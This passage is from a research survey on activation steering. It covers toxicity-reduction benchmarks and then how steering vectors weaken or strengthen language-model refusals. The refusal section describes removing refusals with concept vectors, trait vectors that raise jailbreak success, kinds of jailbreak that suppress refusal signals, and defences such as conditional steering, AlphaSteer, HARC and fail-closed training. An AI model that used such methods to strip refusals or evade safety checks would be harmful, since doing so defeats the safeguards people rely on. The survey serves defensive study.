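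In experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the target probability also did not reliably predict how steering would change the answer. Researchers trained a classifier at each layer to detect requests for an answer in Python, and steered every layer where the classifier was accurate enough. With a target of 0.9, the model answered a question about making coffee with Python code, although the code was simplistic and the text repetitive. When they steered in the opposite direction on a prompt that explicitly asked for Python code to solve a puzzle, a target of 0.9 left the answer unchanged. A target of 0.99 removed the code but badly damaged the answer, which broke off.

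The logit of 0.99 is 4.6 and the logit of 0.9 is 2.2, so raising the target from 0.9 to 0.99 requires a considerably longer step at each layer. With a milder prompt that asked for a solution "with PC", the results were reversed, and the answer contained no code at 0.9 but the code came back at 0.99. In each case, the classifiers' probabilities reached their targets at the steered layers, even when the answer didn't change at all.

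Steering also can't give a model an ability it lacks. Classifiers for Arabic were highly accurate in the same model, but steered answers were incomplete or nonsensical text with a few Arabic characters, and no target the researchers tried fixed this. The model also struggled when they asked it to write in Arabic. It could recognise a request for Arabic much better than it could write the language, and the classifier measured only recognition.

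## Reducing toxic output by steering away from toxicity

Steering can bring a probe's probability to its target without changing the text much, so toxicity experiments score the text the model writes. Usually, the model continues prompts from RealToxicityPrompts with and without steering, and researchers compare the average toxicity scores of the continuations. The most common scorer has been the Perspective API, which returns a number between 0 and 1.

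A model can also avoid toxicity by writing nonsense, so researchers usually report perplexity as well. If a second language model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A text in which every token had a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10.

### GCAV on the most toxic prompts

Zhang and colleagues tested GCAV on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B. They used the 1,000 most toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and calculated perplexity with the 13-billion-parameter chat version. They compared GCAV with activation addition, a prompt that asks for non-toxic text, and Arithmetic, a decoding method that combines next-token probabilities without changing the activations.

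| Method | Toxicity, chat | Perplexity, chat | Toxicity, base | Perplexity, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.181 | 13.7 | 0.415 | 6.2 |
| Prompt | 0.191 | 60.0 | 0.445 | 4.3 |
| Activation addition | 0.162 | 34.1 | 0.403 | 6.6 |
| Arithmetic | 0.163 | 6.8 | 0.214 | 173.9 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 8.2 | 0.349 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 21.3 | 0.396 | 5.5 |

On the chat model, GCAV-Output halved the average score, while activation addition lowered it by 10%. On the base model, the better version of GCAV lowered it by only 16%. Steering may have worked better on the chat model because safety training had already taught it polite ways to continue, so steering only had to make them more likely. The best result on each model came from a different version of GCAV, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which version to use.

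Arithmetic had the lowest toxicity on the base model, but its continuations were often short and unrelated to the prompt, such as "What?" and "Me too". Zhang and colleagues excluded it from the comparison because of its perplexity.

That decision was sensible, but perplexity is a crude reason for it. The perplexities in the table cover the prompt and continuation together, so they depend on the continuation's length. Suppose a 15-token prompt has an average surprise (−ln p) of 5 per token, and each continuation token has a surprise of 1. With a 100-token continuation, the perplexity is about 4.6. With a 5-token continuation of the same quality, it is about 55. A method that makes the model write more can therefore make its output look more fluent than it is.

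They also calculated perplexity on the continuation alone. By that measure GCAV-Output was slightly more fluent than the unsteered chat model (72 against 75), although it was less fluent by the first measure (21.3 against 13.7). The second measure also has a weakness, because it doesn't penalize a fluent continuation that ignores the prompt.

The prompt raised toxicity in both models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that toxic words in the prompt may encourage toxic output. A single unsuccessful prompt is a weak baseline, though. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) uses a stronger one, selected from candidates that ranged from "Do not generate toxic content" to a list of strict rules. Of the prompts that still gave coherent text, it had the lowest toxicity on separate test prompts. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) gives some support to steering as a way to remove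 toxicity. Earlier work had found prompting and fine-tuning better than steering at adding a concept to a model's output, but this study found them less effective at removing toxicity.

### Random prompts and film reviews

Most prompts are not extremely toxic, so Zhang and colleagues also tested 1,000 random prompts. The chat model's average toxicity fell from 0.096 to 0.062 with GCAV-Output and to 0.085 with activation addition. The base model's toxicity fell only from 0.112 to 0.100, and the perplexity of the continuations alone rose from 83 to 101.

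In the sentiment test, the models had to continue the first 32 tokens of each of 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive way. A separate classifier based on RoBERTa evaluated the results.

| Method | Success, chat | Perplexity, chat | Success, base | Perplexity, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.528 | 2.7 | 0.478 | 3.7 |
| Activation addition | 0.424 | 24.9 | 0.455 | 3.7 |
| Arithmetic | 0.484 | 10.4 | 0.496 | 45.4 |
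| GCAV-Input | 0.501 | 16.7 | 0.469 | 4.4 |
| GCAV-Output | 0.557 | 5.1 | 0.483 | 4.0 |

The evidence that GCAV outperforms the other methods comes mostly from the toxicity results on the chat model, although Zhang and colleagues say it did so consistently. With 1,000 reviews, each success rate has a standard error of about 0.016, so GCAV-Output's lead of 0.03 over the prompt on the chat model could be due to chance. On the base model, Arithmetic had the highest success rate, and GCAV-Output was level with the prompt.

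Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Newer small models often produce less toxic text even without steering, and developers now train them differently, so steering may not reduce their toxicity by the same amount.

### Preventing toxicity before it starts

The most toxic prompts ask a method to rescue a text that has already turned hostile. Cheng and Amo Alonso tested LiSeCo on the opposite problem, which is to keep a harmless opening from becoming toxic. They used the base versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and built the test in four steps:

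1. Cut comments from a Jigsaw dataset of Wikipedia discussions to their first ten words.
2. Keep the openings that are not themselves toxic.
3. Let the unsteered model continue them, and pick those that it continued in a toxic way.
4. Add an equal number that it continued harmlessly.

This gave 160 to 186 prompts per model. The probes were about 90% accurate in the middle layers, and LiSeCo steered every layer after the eighth. The researchers measured fluency with Qwen 2.5, a model from another family, because language models tend to give their own writing better scores.

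On openings that had led to toxic text, LiSeCo was competitive with the other methods and usually produced the most natural text. The fair comparison was with AcT, which learns to map the activations of toxic texts onto those of harmless ones. Activation addition was a weak baseline because every strength of 1 or more made the models repeat tokens, and the best setting the researchers found was 1. On openings that the model had continued harmlessly, LiSeCo mostly left the text unchanged, whereas the other methods often made it less natural.

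As with sentiment, lower probe targets steadily reduced the share of toxic continuations, but not to zero, and LiSeCo could move toxicity over a narrower range than sentiment. Cheng and Amo Alonso also noticed that LiSeCo worked less well on prompts that already had the unwanted property, and they recommend it for prevention. This may partly explain why GCAV, which takes the same kind of step, achieved so little on the base model's most toxic prompts.

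The test slightly favours every steering method. The researchers put a prompt in the toxic half if one unsteered continuation was toxic, and a second attempt without steering would sometimes have been harmless. This effect is probably small because the sampling settings allowed little randomness. A bigger concern is that the same RoBERTa classifier labelled the probes' training data and scored the output. Cheng and Amo Alonso needed this to test whether control of the activations carried over to the text, but it means that any mistake the classifier makes is built into the steering direction and then counted as success in the results.

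### Separate directions for different kinds of toxicity

Toxicity includes insults, threats, obscenity and hatred of groups, which may not all share one direction. Cho, Kim and Ko (2025), in *DAPI*, suspected that a single vector mostly represents whichever kind of toxicity is most common in its training data. Their 159,571 Wikipedia comments included 8,449 obscene ones, 7,877 insults, 1,405 attacks on identity and only 478 threats.

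They trained a vector for each of these four kinds and a fifth for 5,707 toxic comments that fitted none of them. Some of the vectors came out very similar, so they added a penalty to the training objective:

L = classification loss + 0.01 × Σ|cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|

The sum runs over all pairs of vectors. The penalty lowered the average similarity from about 0.36 to 0.25, though the insult and obscenity vectors remained similar, at 0.71.

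At each new token, DAPI compares the five vectors with the text's average activation in the last block and subtracts the most similar one from the last token's activation. If none has a positive similarity, it doesn't steer. It also adjusts the steering strength according to how much steering would change the next token's probabilities.

Cho and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019, with 1,199 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts that are especially likely to produce toxic text. The perplexity figures are for ordinary Wikipedia text.

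| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.415 | 18.77 |
| Activation addition | 0.332 | 22.31 |
| DExperts (decoding with a toxic and a non-toxic model) | 0.149 | 58.18 |
| Single toxicity vector | 0.224 | 20.11 |
| DAPI | 0.089 | 18.78 |

DAPI lowered toxicity by 79% with almost no change in perplexity. Perplexity was measured on encyclopedia text, which DAPI seldom has a reason to steer, so the result shows that the method has little effect on harmless text. It doesn't show whether the steered continuations are fluent.

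The results for each kind of toxicity only partly fit the explanation about rare categories. The table uses a fixed steering strength, so only the number of vectors varies.

| Kind of prompt | No steering | Single vector | Several vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene | 0.455 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Insult | 0.378 | 0.202 | 0.108 |
| Identity attack | 0.465 | 0.315 | 0.139 |
| Threat | 0.534 | 0.313 | 0.148 |

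The single vector did worst on identity attacks and threats, as predicted, but it lowered the toxicity of threats by 41% even though the training data had only 478 examples of them. Using several vectors also helped a lot with insults, which are common. Without the fifth vector, the other four, which cover named kinds of toxicity, gave a toxicity of 0.274, worse than the single vector's 0.224. So much of DAPI's advantage comes from the fifth vector, which covers toxicity that has no specific label. Cho and colleagues take this as a sign that the human categories are incomplete.

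### Toxicity against accuracy

A developer has to weigh a reduction in toxicity against damage to the model's other abilities. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared methods under the same limits on damage. They set each method to the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by no more than 5% and lowering accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, by no more than 3%. The test prompts came from TET, a dataset of prompts designed to provoke toxic text. Both columns for each model are percentages.

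| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B: toxicity | MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | MMLU | Qwen 2.5 7B: toxicity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 60.8 | 18.5 | 53.1 | 29.4 | 74.2 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 13.7 | 60.0 | 4.5 | 51.8 | 14.2 | 73.1 |
| Inference-time intervention | 16.5 | 59.8 | 7.0 | 52.2 | 18.8 | 72.7 |
| MERA | 13.2 | 59.3 | 4.6 | 52.2 | 15.3 | 72.1 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 59.1 | 14.1 | 53.1 | 11.1 | 74.3 |
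| Contrastive activation addition with DSAS | 8.6 | 59.8 | 3.5 | 51.8 | 9.8 | 73.0 |
| Inference-time intervention with DSAS | 11.8 | 60.0 | 3.2 | 51.5 | 13.8 | 72.7 |

The first two steering methods use a fixed strength. MERA and DSAS adjust the strength with a probe, and CAST turns steering on or off for each input.

MERA sets the steering strength with a probe, but in this comparison it did no better than contrastive activation addition, which uses a fixed difference of means. DSAS improved both fixed methods in all three models, with a similar loss of accuracy, because it leaves most tokens almost unchanged and so lets the developer steer the rest more strongly before reaching the limits. On the largest model, CAST left accuracy intact and came within 1.4 points of DSAS's toxicity, but it reduced toxicity much less on Gemma.

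Nobody has labelled which tokens make a sentence toxic, so the team trained the DSAS probe on the average activation of each sentence. They first reduced these averages to five directions of variation, because 64 sentences are too few to fit thousands of weights reliably. At generation time, however, the probe scores single tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, the tokens the probe classed as toxic and harmless were 2.84 times as far apart as the sentence averages, so a shift calculated from the averages is too short for tokens. DSAS therefore works best with a larger overall strength than the original method.

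In a harmless test, the team steered a model away from bananas and towards stock refusals, then had it continue the words "Once upon a time". Without steering, the model began a story about an old man and his two sons. With contrastive activation addition at a fixed strength, it produced remarks about programming. With DSAS, it began a story similar to the unsteered one, about an old man with many children.

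### Results on newer models

More recent work steers models that are less toxic to begin with. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that treats the layers as roughly linear near each activation. On prompts from the Jigsaw comments, the method lowered toxicity from 8.4% to 0.06% in Llama 3.2 1B, from 7.2% to 0.2% in Llama 3 8B, and from 3.4% to zero in Gemma 2 9B. Perplexity rose by 18% in Llama 3.2 1B and 14% in Gemma 2 9B, well over the 5% that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues allowed.

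With toxicity this close to zero, the score no longer distinguishes good methods, and side effects matter more. *GAPS* (2026), which applies a separate gate to each number in an activation, uses Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 1.7B and measures perplexity and MMLU as well as toxicity on 5,000 continuations per setting. These are small models, and MMLU mostly tests whether a model can pick the right letter on multiple-choice questions. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found that steering often reduces naturalness and the ability to follow instructions, neither of which MMLU measures.

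### Vague and repetitive text

A lower average toxicity can mean that a model continues the same conversation more politely, or that it stops engaging with the prompt. If a steered model answered half of the prompts with a stock phrase that scores 0.02 and wrote as before on the other half, an average of 0.181 would fall to 0.10, more than halfway to GCAV's result. Perplexity could improve too, because stock phrases are predictable.

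Arithmetic's "Me too" is an example of this. Perplexity exposed it in that case, but *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* found perplexity a poor guide to the fluency of individual texts. The type-token ratio, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, matched fluency best. It detects repetition well, since "lovely lovely lovely day" scores 2/4 = 0.5. But "Me too" scores 1, the highest possible score, so the ratio would miss the evasive answers that perplexity exposed.

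A language model can judge fluency instead. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025), which steers with sparse autoencoder features, used GPT-4o mini to judge 250 outputs. At a constant strength of 1.5 or more, nearly everything GPT-2 wrote was incoherent, while a Gemma model stayed about as fluent as before at most strengths. Steering only when the text needed it largely preserved GPT-2's fluency. A strength that leaves one model fluent may therefore make another incoherent, and measuring toxicity alone would miss this.

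Human ratings are rarer. Cho and colleagues asked four language-processing experts to compare pairs of continuations for 100 prompts. The experts chose DAPI's text as less toxic more often than text from unsteered GPT-2 or any rival method, and found it as natural as the unsteered text. These ratings are better evidence of DAPI's fluency than its perplexity score is. But they cover only one method on an old model, and judging which text is "more natural and contextually coherent" doesn't quite test whether the text stays on the same subject.

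### Bias in the scorer and in the direction

According to Hartmann and colleagues, the Perspective API flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, and misses much implicit hate and hate against marginalised groups. It rated an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A steered model could lower its toxicity score by replacing insults with insinuations, or by not writing about gay people or black people. The API's scores also have no fixed scale, so a fall from 0.181 to 0.088 doesn't mean that the text is half as toxic or that half as many people would object to it.

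DAPI gives a direct reason to worry about avoidance. To see what each vector represented, Cho and colleagues looked up the closest words in GPT-2's vocabulary. For threats, these included "kill" and "stabbing". For identity attacks, they were "homosexuals", "gays", "lesbians" and "LGBT", which name groups and are not slurs.

DAPI subtracts its vector w, scaled by a strength α, in the last block, where the model computes the next token's logits almost directly from the activation. This lowers the logit of a token with output weights u by about α(w·u). If, hypothetically, w·u is 0.1 for "gays" and 0 for "people", Cho and colleagues' fixed strength of 17 lowers the first logit by 1.7 and makes "gays" about 5.5 times less likely relative to "people". The direction of this effect follows from the list of words, though the values of w·u are invented. Because DAPI chooses the vector closest to the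 text so far, a harmless text about gay people is probably among the most likely to trigger this effect.

Perspective would then give better scores to text that omits such words, since it has tended to score them as toxic even in harmless sentences. A fairer test would steer the model on harmless prompts about different groups and count how often the continuation fails to mention the group. The problem resembles abuse classifiers' over-reliance on negative emotion, but here it would change what the model writes as well as how a classifier labels the text.

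Many studies also take their steering data and final score from closely related sources. *GAPS*, for example, sorts prompts into toxic and non-toxic using the Perspective scores included in RealToxicityPrompts. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation, because a method gets credit for learning the scorer's mistakes.

### After the Perspective API

The Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw will close it at the end of the month. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access in February and offers no help with moving to another service. Researchers still relied on the API this year, for example in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026), whose models include Qwen 3 8B.

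The alternatives have problems of their own:

- Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, learned from Jigsaw's public datasets, so it inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity.
- OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the company can change the model behind it without changing its name.
- Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let the user write the definition of harm, so two studies may measure different things under the same label.

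Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, and Cheng and Amo Alonso, had already switched from Perspective to an open RoBERTa classifier. Anyone can keep a copy of this classifier and repeat the measurement, which was never possible with Perspective. But like Perspective, it was trained on Jigsaw's comments, so the switch improves repeatability more than it changes the definition of toxicity.

Comparisons with older work will be harder. The retraining that almost halved the number of toxic texts in RealToxicityPrompts also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark, so a difference between two papers' toxicity scores may come from when the tests were run rather than from the steering. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts, which can serve as a baseline for checking new classifiers but can't be used to score newly steered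 text. For new evaluations, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

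## How steering weakens refusals and what protects them

Steering can reduce a model's refusals as easily as it can reduce toxicity. In 2024, Xu and colleagues used safety concept vectors to remove refusals in seven open-weight models, with an average success rate of 99.14% by keyword matching. That figure measures how often refusals disappeared, not how often the models gave harmful help.

### What keyword matching counts

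Keyword matching counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". But an answer without these phrases can still be useless to an attacker because it is off topic, too vague or made incoherent by the steering. It may also be a refusal in other words.

Suppose a steered model answers 100 harmful requests. One answer contains a listed refusal phrase, 55 give usable help, 25 are vague or harmless, and 19 are repetitive nonsense. Keyword matching gives a 99% success rate, although only 55% of the answers are harmful. Strong steering often produces broken text, so the gap could be large. Keyword matching can also undercount successes, since it treats an answer that apologises and then complies as a refusal.

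Arditi and colleagues dealt with this by scoring each answer twice, once for refusal phrases and once for harmful content, with the guard model Llama Guard 2 doing the second check. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure, in which a judge first decides whether the answer gives usable help towards the harmful goal, regardless of any warnings or apologies around it. Repetitive and unclear answers count as neither refusals nor harmful compliance, so the two rates need not add up to 100%.

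### An audit of ordinary steering vectors

A steering vector can weaken refusals even if it was built for another purpose. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. They deliberately chose traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs, and built vectors for them using contrastive activation addition.

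The experiments applied steering of varying strength, in both directions, to six chat models: Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B, and Qwen 2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Each model received 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, in plain form and with two simple kinds of jailbreak wording (phrasing meant to get around refusals). GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible, so broken text did not count as a successful attack.

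On plain requests, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 points. With 100 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, so some of these changes may be noise. Under jailbreak wording, steering raised attack success by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the model and the trait, and these changes are far too large to be noise. In the paper's leading example, Qwen 14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering, 42% when steered towards self-awareness, and 80% when the same steering was combined with a jailbreak. The rise from 4% to 42% is much larger than was typical for plain requests.

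The effect of steering towards a trait was hard to predict from the trait's name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally raised attack success, as one might expect from a more compliant model. But the vectors for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Within the Qwen family, larger models were harder to attack without steering but changed more when steered.

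The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered attack success but also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. The self-awareness vector made them refuse fewer, so a developer who tested it only on harmless requests would see an improvement.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues traced these effects to how the steering vectors aligned with each model's refusal direction. They computed that direction as Arditi and colleagues had done, then measured its cosine similarity to every steering vector. Attack success rose with vectors that pointed partly against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed partly along it.

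They then fitted a line for each model that predicts how fast attack success changes with steering strength from the vector's cosine similarity. They also tested the cause directly by removing the overlapping part of each vector v before steering:

v′ = v − (v·r)r

where r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If r = (0.6, 0.8) and v = (1, −2), the dot product is −1, so the vector points partly against refusal. Removing that part gives (1.6, −1.2), which is at a right angle to r.

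The table gives the line fits under the jailbreak wording with the clearest effect. The last column shows how much the removal shrank the average change in attack success across plain requests and both jailbreaks.

| Model | Variance explained by overlap | Slope of the line | Reduction after removing overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 2% | 1 | 11% |
| Llama 7B | 87% | −37 | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | −82 | 15% |
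| Qwen 7B | 85% | −125 | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 91% | −181 | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 88% | −193 | 19% |

Qwen 32B's slope of −193 means that steering with a vector whose cosine similarity to the refusal direction is −0.1 raises attack success by about 19 points per unit of steering strength. The same similarity in Llama 7B would raise it by about 4 points.

Qwen 3B, the smallest model, seems to break the pattern, but steering changed its attack success by only 1.4 points on average under this jailbreak, compared with 20.6 points in Qwen 14B, so there was little change for the overlap to explain. The fits also use few data points (about nine vectors for Qwen 3B, judging from its correlation and p-value), so the exact percentages are less certain than they look.

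A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction r predicts most of the variation in how vectors affect refusals, yet removing the overlap eliminates only about a fifth of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal may depend on several directions, not just r, and that later layers may recreate the overlap after it is removed. The first reason would also explain the strong correlation if vectors that oppose r tend to oppose the other refusal directions too. Overlap with r would then predict the total effect well but cause only part of it.

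*Steering Externalities* (2026) describes a similar shift caused by steering for harmless purposes. The steering moved activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones and changed the probabilities of the first few tokens, which largely determine whether the model refuses.

### Separating the safety cost from the intended effect

If the refusal direction explains too little of how steering weakens refusals, one can search for a better direction to remove from the steering vector. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (August 2026), Li and Kasneci learn a unit vector u for each steering vector v and steer with v − (v·u)u instead. They call the method CAST, but it is unrelated to conditional activation steering, a defence with the same abbreviation.

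Training optimizes u to keep the steered model as likely to refuse harmful requests as the unsteered model, within two limits. One limits how far the output may move from that of the original vector on prompts about the steered trait, and the other limits how much refusal may increase on harmless prompts. The weight on each limit rises when the current u violates it and falls when u satisfies it, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

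To measure lost refusals without generating and judging whole answers, the method looks at tokens that typically appear in refusals, such as "cannot":

D = Σ p(s) ln(p(s) / q(s))

Here p(s) is the unsteered model's probability of token s, and q(s) is the steered model's. With one such token, D would be 0.8 × ln 4 = 1.11 if its probability fell from 0.8 to 0.2, and −0.09 if it rose from 0.8 to 0.9. Because D can be negative, the search may make the model refuse more than it did unsteered.

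Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions: plain requests, three jailbreak templates used in training, and three automated attacks held out from the search. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst case in brackets.

| Steering | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% (43.5%) | 9.0% (20.6%) | 1.5% (4.7%) |
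| Original vector | 35.0% (63.5%) | 26.8% (59.5%) | 12.5% (51.2%) |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% (61.4%) | 18.8% (35.9%) | 10.8% (51.4%) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% (29.5%) | 7.5% (20.3%) | 2.3% (8.3%) |

Removing the standard refusal direction helped little except in Qwen 14B, a result consistent with the earlier audit. Removing the learned direction brought attack success close to or below the unsteered rate. It also worked against the three unseen attacks, so the direction probably encodes more than the wording of the training templates.

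The cleaned vectors kept most of their intended effect. According to a GPT judge that scored the traits from 0 to 10, they had on average 105% of the original effect in Qwen 7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen 14B. Refusals of ordinary instructions hardly changed. Refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose to at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's rate.

The harm to safety can be removed without much loss, but only if the search is constrained to preserve everything else. When the researchers dropped both limits for the corrigibility vector in Llama, refusals of harmless requests rose by 50 points and the trait score fell well below the unsteered level. Removing two directions instead of one from a power-seeking vector in Qwen 7B lowered attack success a little further but halved the intended effect. The tests covered only the three traits that were easiest to steer, and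 each new vector needs its own search.

### Whether models represent harmfulness and refusal separately

All these repairs assume that researchers know what the refusal direction represents, which the usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests can't establish. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* describes tests on harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

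The researchers compared activations at two tokens. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model accepted clustered with other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused clustered with other harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat template's closing tokens, both clustered with requests that the model had treated the same way. The researchers therefore took the difference of means at the first position as a harmfulness direction and at the second as a refusal direction. Harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

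Adding either the harmfulness vector or the refusal vector to the model's activations on a harmless request makes it refuse, so refusal rates can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model should answer with "Certainly" for a harmful request and "No" for a harmless one. Steering harmless requests along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

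The first of these findings is more convincing, because the harmfulness vector produced an affirmative answer, and a vector for refusal words should do the opposite. The "No" under refusal steering is ambiguous, because it is the correct answer and also resembles a refusal. A reader of the authors' summary on the forum LessWrong similarly objected that a model that really refused would decline to answer the question. The authors replied that the refusal direction may work in a shallow way, by making the model produce refusal words.

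In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found further evidence in Llama 3.1 8B. The two directions were most alike around layer 12 and almost at a right angle by layer 27. At that layer, successful jailbreaks of different kinds affected them differently:

- Prompts that gave the model a persona suppressed refusal but left harmfulness active.
- Requests that another model had reworded to sound innocent had the reverse effect.
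- Requests disguised as code suppressed both.

This would be hard to explain if the two vectors represented a single concept. Chua and colleagues also looked at activations while the models wrote their answers. For persona prompts and reworded requests, both signals returned strongly after the models had begun the harmful answer, which was too late to stop it.

The harmfulness signal can therefore be used to detect harmful requests even when the model doesn't refuse them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a detector built from Qwen 2's activations was 75% accurate on harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. The signal also remained after fine-tuning that taught the model to accept harmful requests.

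### Steering towards refusal only when needed

Adding a refusal vector to every prompt blocks attacks very well, but it also ruins the model for ordinary use. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that adds the refusal vector only when it detects a harmful prompt. The method computes a condition vector from harmful and harmless prompts, then steers only if the similarity between that vector and the model's activation passes a threshold.

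The team tested this on 450 harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions. In Hermes 2 Pro, a model with little safety training, the refusal rate rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on harmful requests and from 1.0% to 2.4% on ordinary instructions. In a small Qwen 1.5 model, it rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful requests and from 0% to 2.2% on ordinary ones.

Other teams got worse results with conditional steering. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the paper's own method, using seven kinds of jailbreak on 100 harmful questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows the average share of attacks blocked, the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered, and accuracy on school mathematics problems.

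| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: blocked | Answered | Maths | Gemma 2 9B: blocked | Answered | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48% | 92% | 81% | 25% | 82% | 79% |
| Refusal vector on every prompt | 100% | 4% | 65% | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Conditional steering | 81% | 90% | 0% | 73% | 76% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 92% | 91% | 84% | 98% | 79% | 79% |

With conditional steering, the model got every maths problem wrong because the detector classed the problems as harmful and triggered refusals. Chua and colleagues found a much smaller drop in Llama's accuracy on the same kind of problem, from 74% to 58%. The size of the loss evidently depends on how the detector is set up. Lee and colleagues took their harmless training examples and harmless test prompts from the same collection, Alpaca, so their test couldn't show how the detector would treat unfamiliar material such as mathematics.

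AlphaSteer replaces the on-off decision with a matrix Δ that computes the steering vector from the activation h:

h′ = h + λΔh

where λ is the steering strength. The method chooses Δ so that Δh is almost zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones. It starts by finding the directions in which harmless activations hardly vary from zero, then lets Δ respond only to those. Suppose that harmless activations always have a second number of 0, as in (3, 0), and a typical harmful activation is (1, 2). Setting Δh to half the second number times r gives exactly r for the harmful activation and nothing for the harmless one. An activation of (1, 1) would receive half of r.

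Overall performance on harmless tasks stayed within 2 points of the unsteered level in all three models tested. In Llama, AlphaSteer blocked only 63% of cipher attacks, although it blocked at least 92% of every other kind. By design, AlphaSteer would barely steer a harmful request whose activation looks like that of a harmless one. Sheng and colleagues left open whether the method works on larger models or on reasoning models.

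*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method from the same family that aims to replace flat refusals with constructive alternatives. The paper's review of earlier work includes AdaSteer, which sets the steering strength using both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and SafeSwitch, which uses a probe to decide when to strengthen refusal.

### Training models to withstand changed activations

Developers can also change the model itself. Chua and colleagues' method, HARC, trains a small adapter so that harmful requests activate the harmfulness and refusal directions together. The penalty for a harmful request is

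L = max(0, m − a) + max(0, m − b)

where a and b are the activation's cosine similarities to the two directions and m is a target. If m is 0.5, a persona prompt with a = 0.6 and b = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the missing refusal signal. The training applies the same penalty to the first 32 tokens of the answer, to catch requests that the model recognises as harmful only once it has started to comply.

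HARC cut the average success rate of four jailbreaks from 43% to 9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63% to 13% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Scores on general tasks stayed the same, and refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 11% to 3.5% in Llama. Another training method cut attack success to 2% in Qwen, but the resulting model refused all of these harmless requests. HARC did worst on harmful requests disguised as code, which still succeeded 29% of the time in Llama and 34% in Qwen. HARC strengthens a signal that already exists, and these requests barely activate either direction.

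Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, try to give a model several independent ways to refuse. Their training repeatedly finds a direction the model relies on to refuse, removes it from the activations along with all the directions found earlier, and teaches the model to refuse anyway. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. When training removed only the newest direction each round, the same test raised attack success to 97%, so the model had kept relying on its earlier directions.

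With this training, six prompt attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average across five models, compared with 2.1 to 11.1% for four other training methods. The difference from the best of these could be due to chance. The training also made models answer fewer harmless requests that sound harmful. On 50 such requests, the share answered fell from 98% to 92% in Llama 3 8B, from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B and from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B. Coalson and Hong counted these answers by keyword matching.

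The test with ten directions covered only those that training had found, and someone with the weights can look for new ones in the defended model. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to defences that harden refusal against one estimated direction. Their own method, *INSEP*, tries to take away the information from which an attacker would estimate the direction. It trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference of means, measured by

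d = (m₁ − m₀)² / (s₁² + s₀²)

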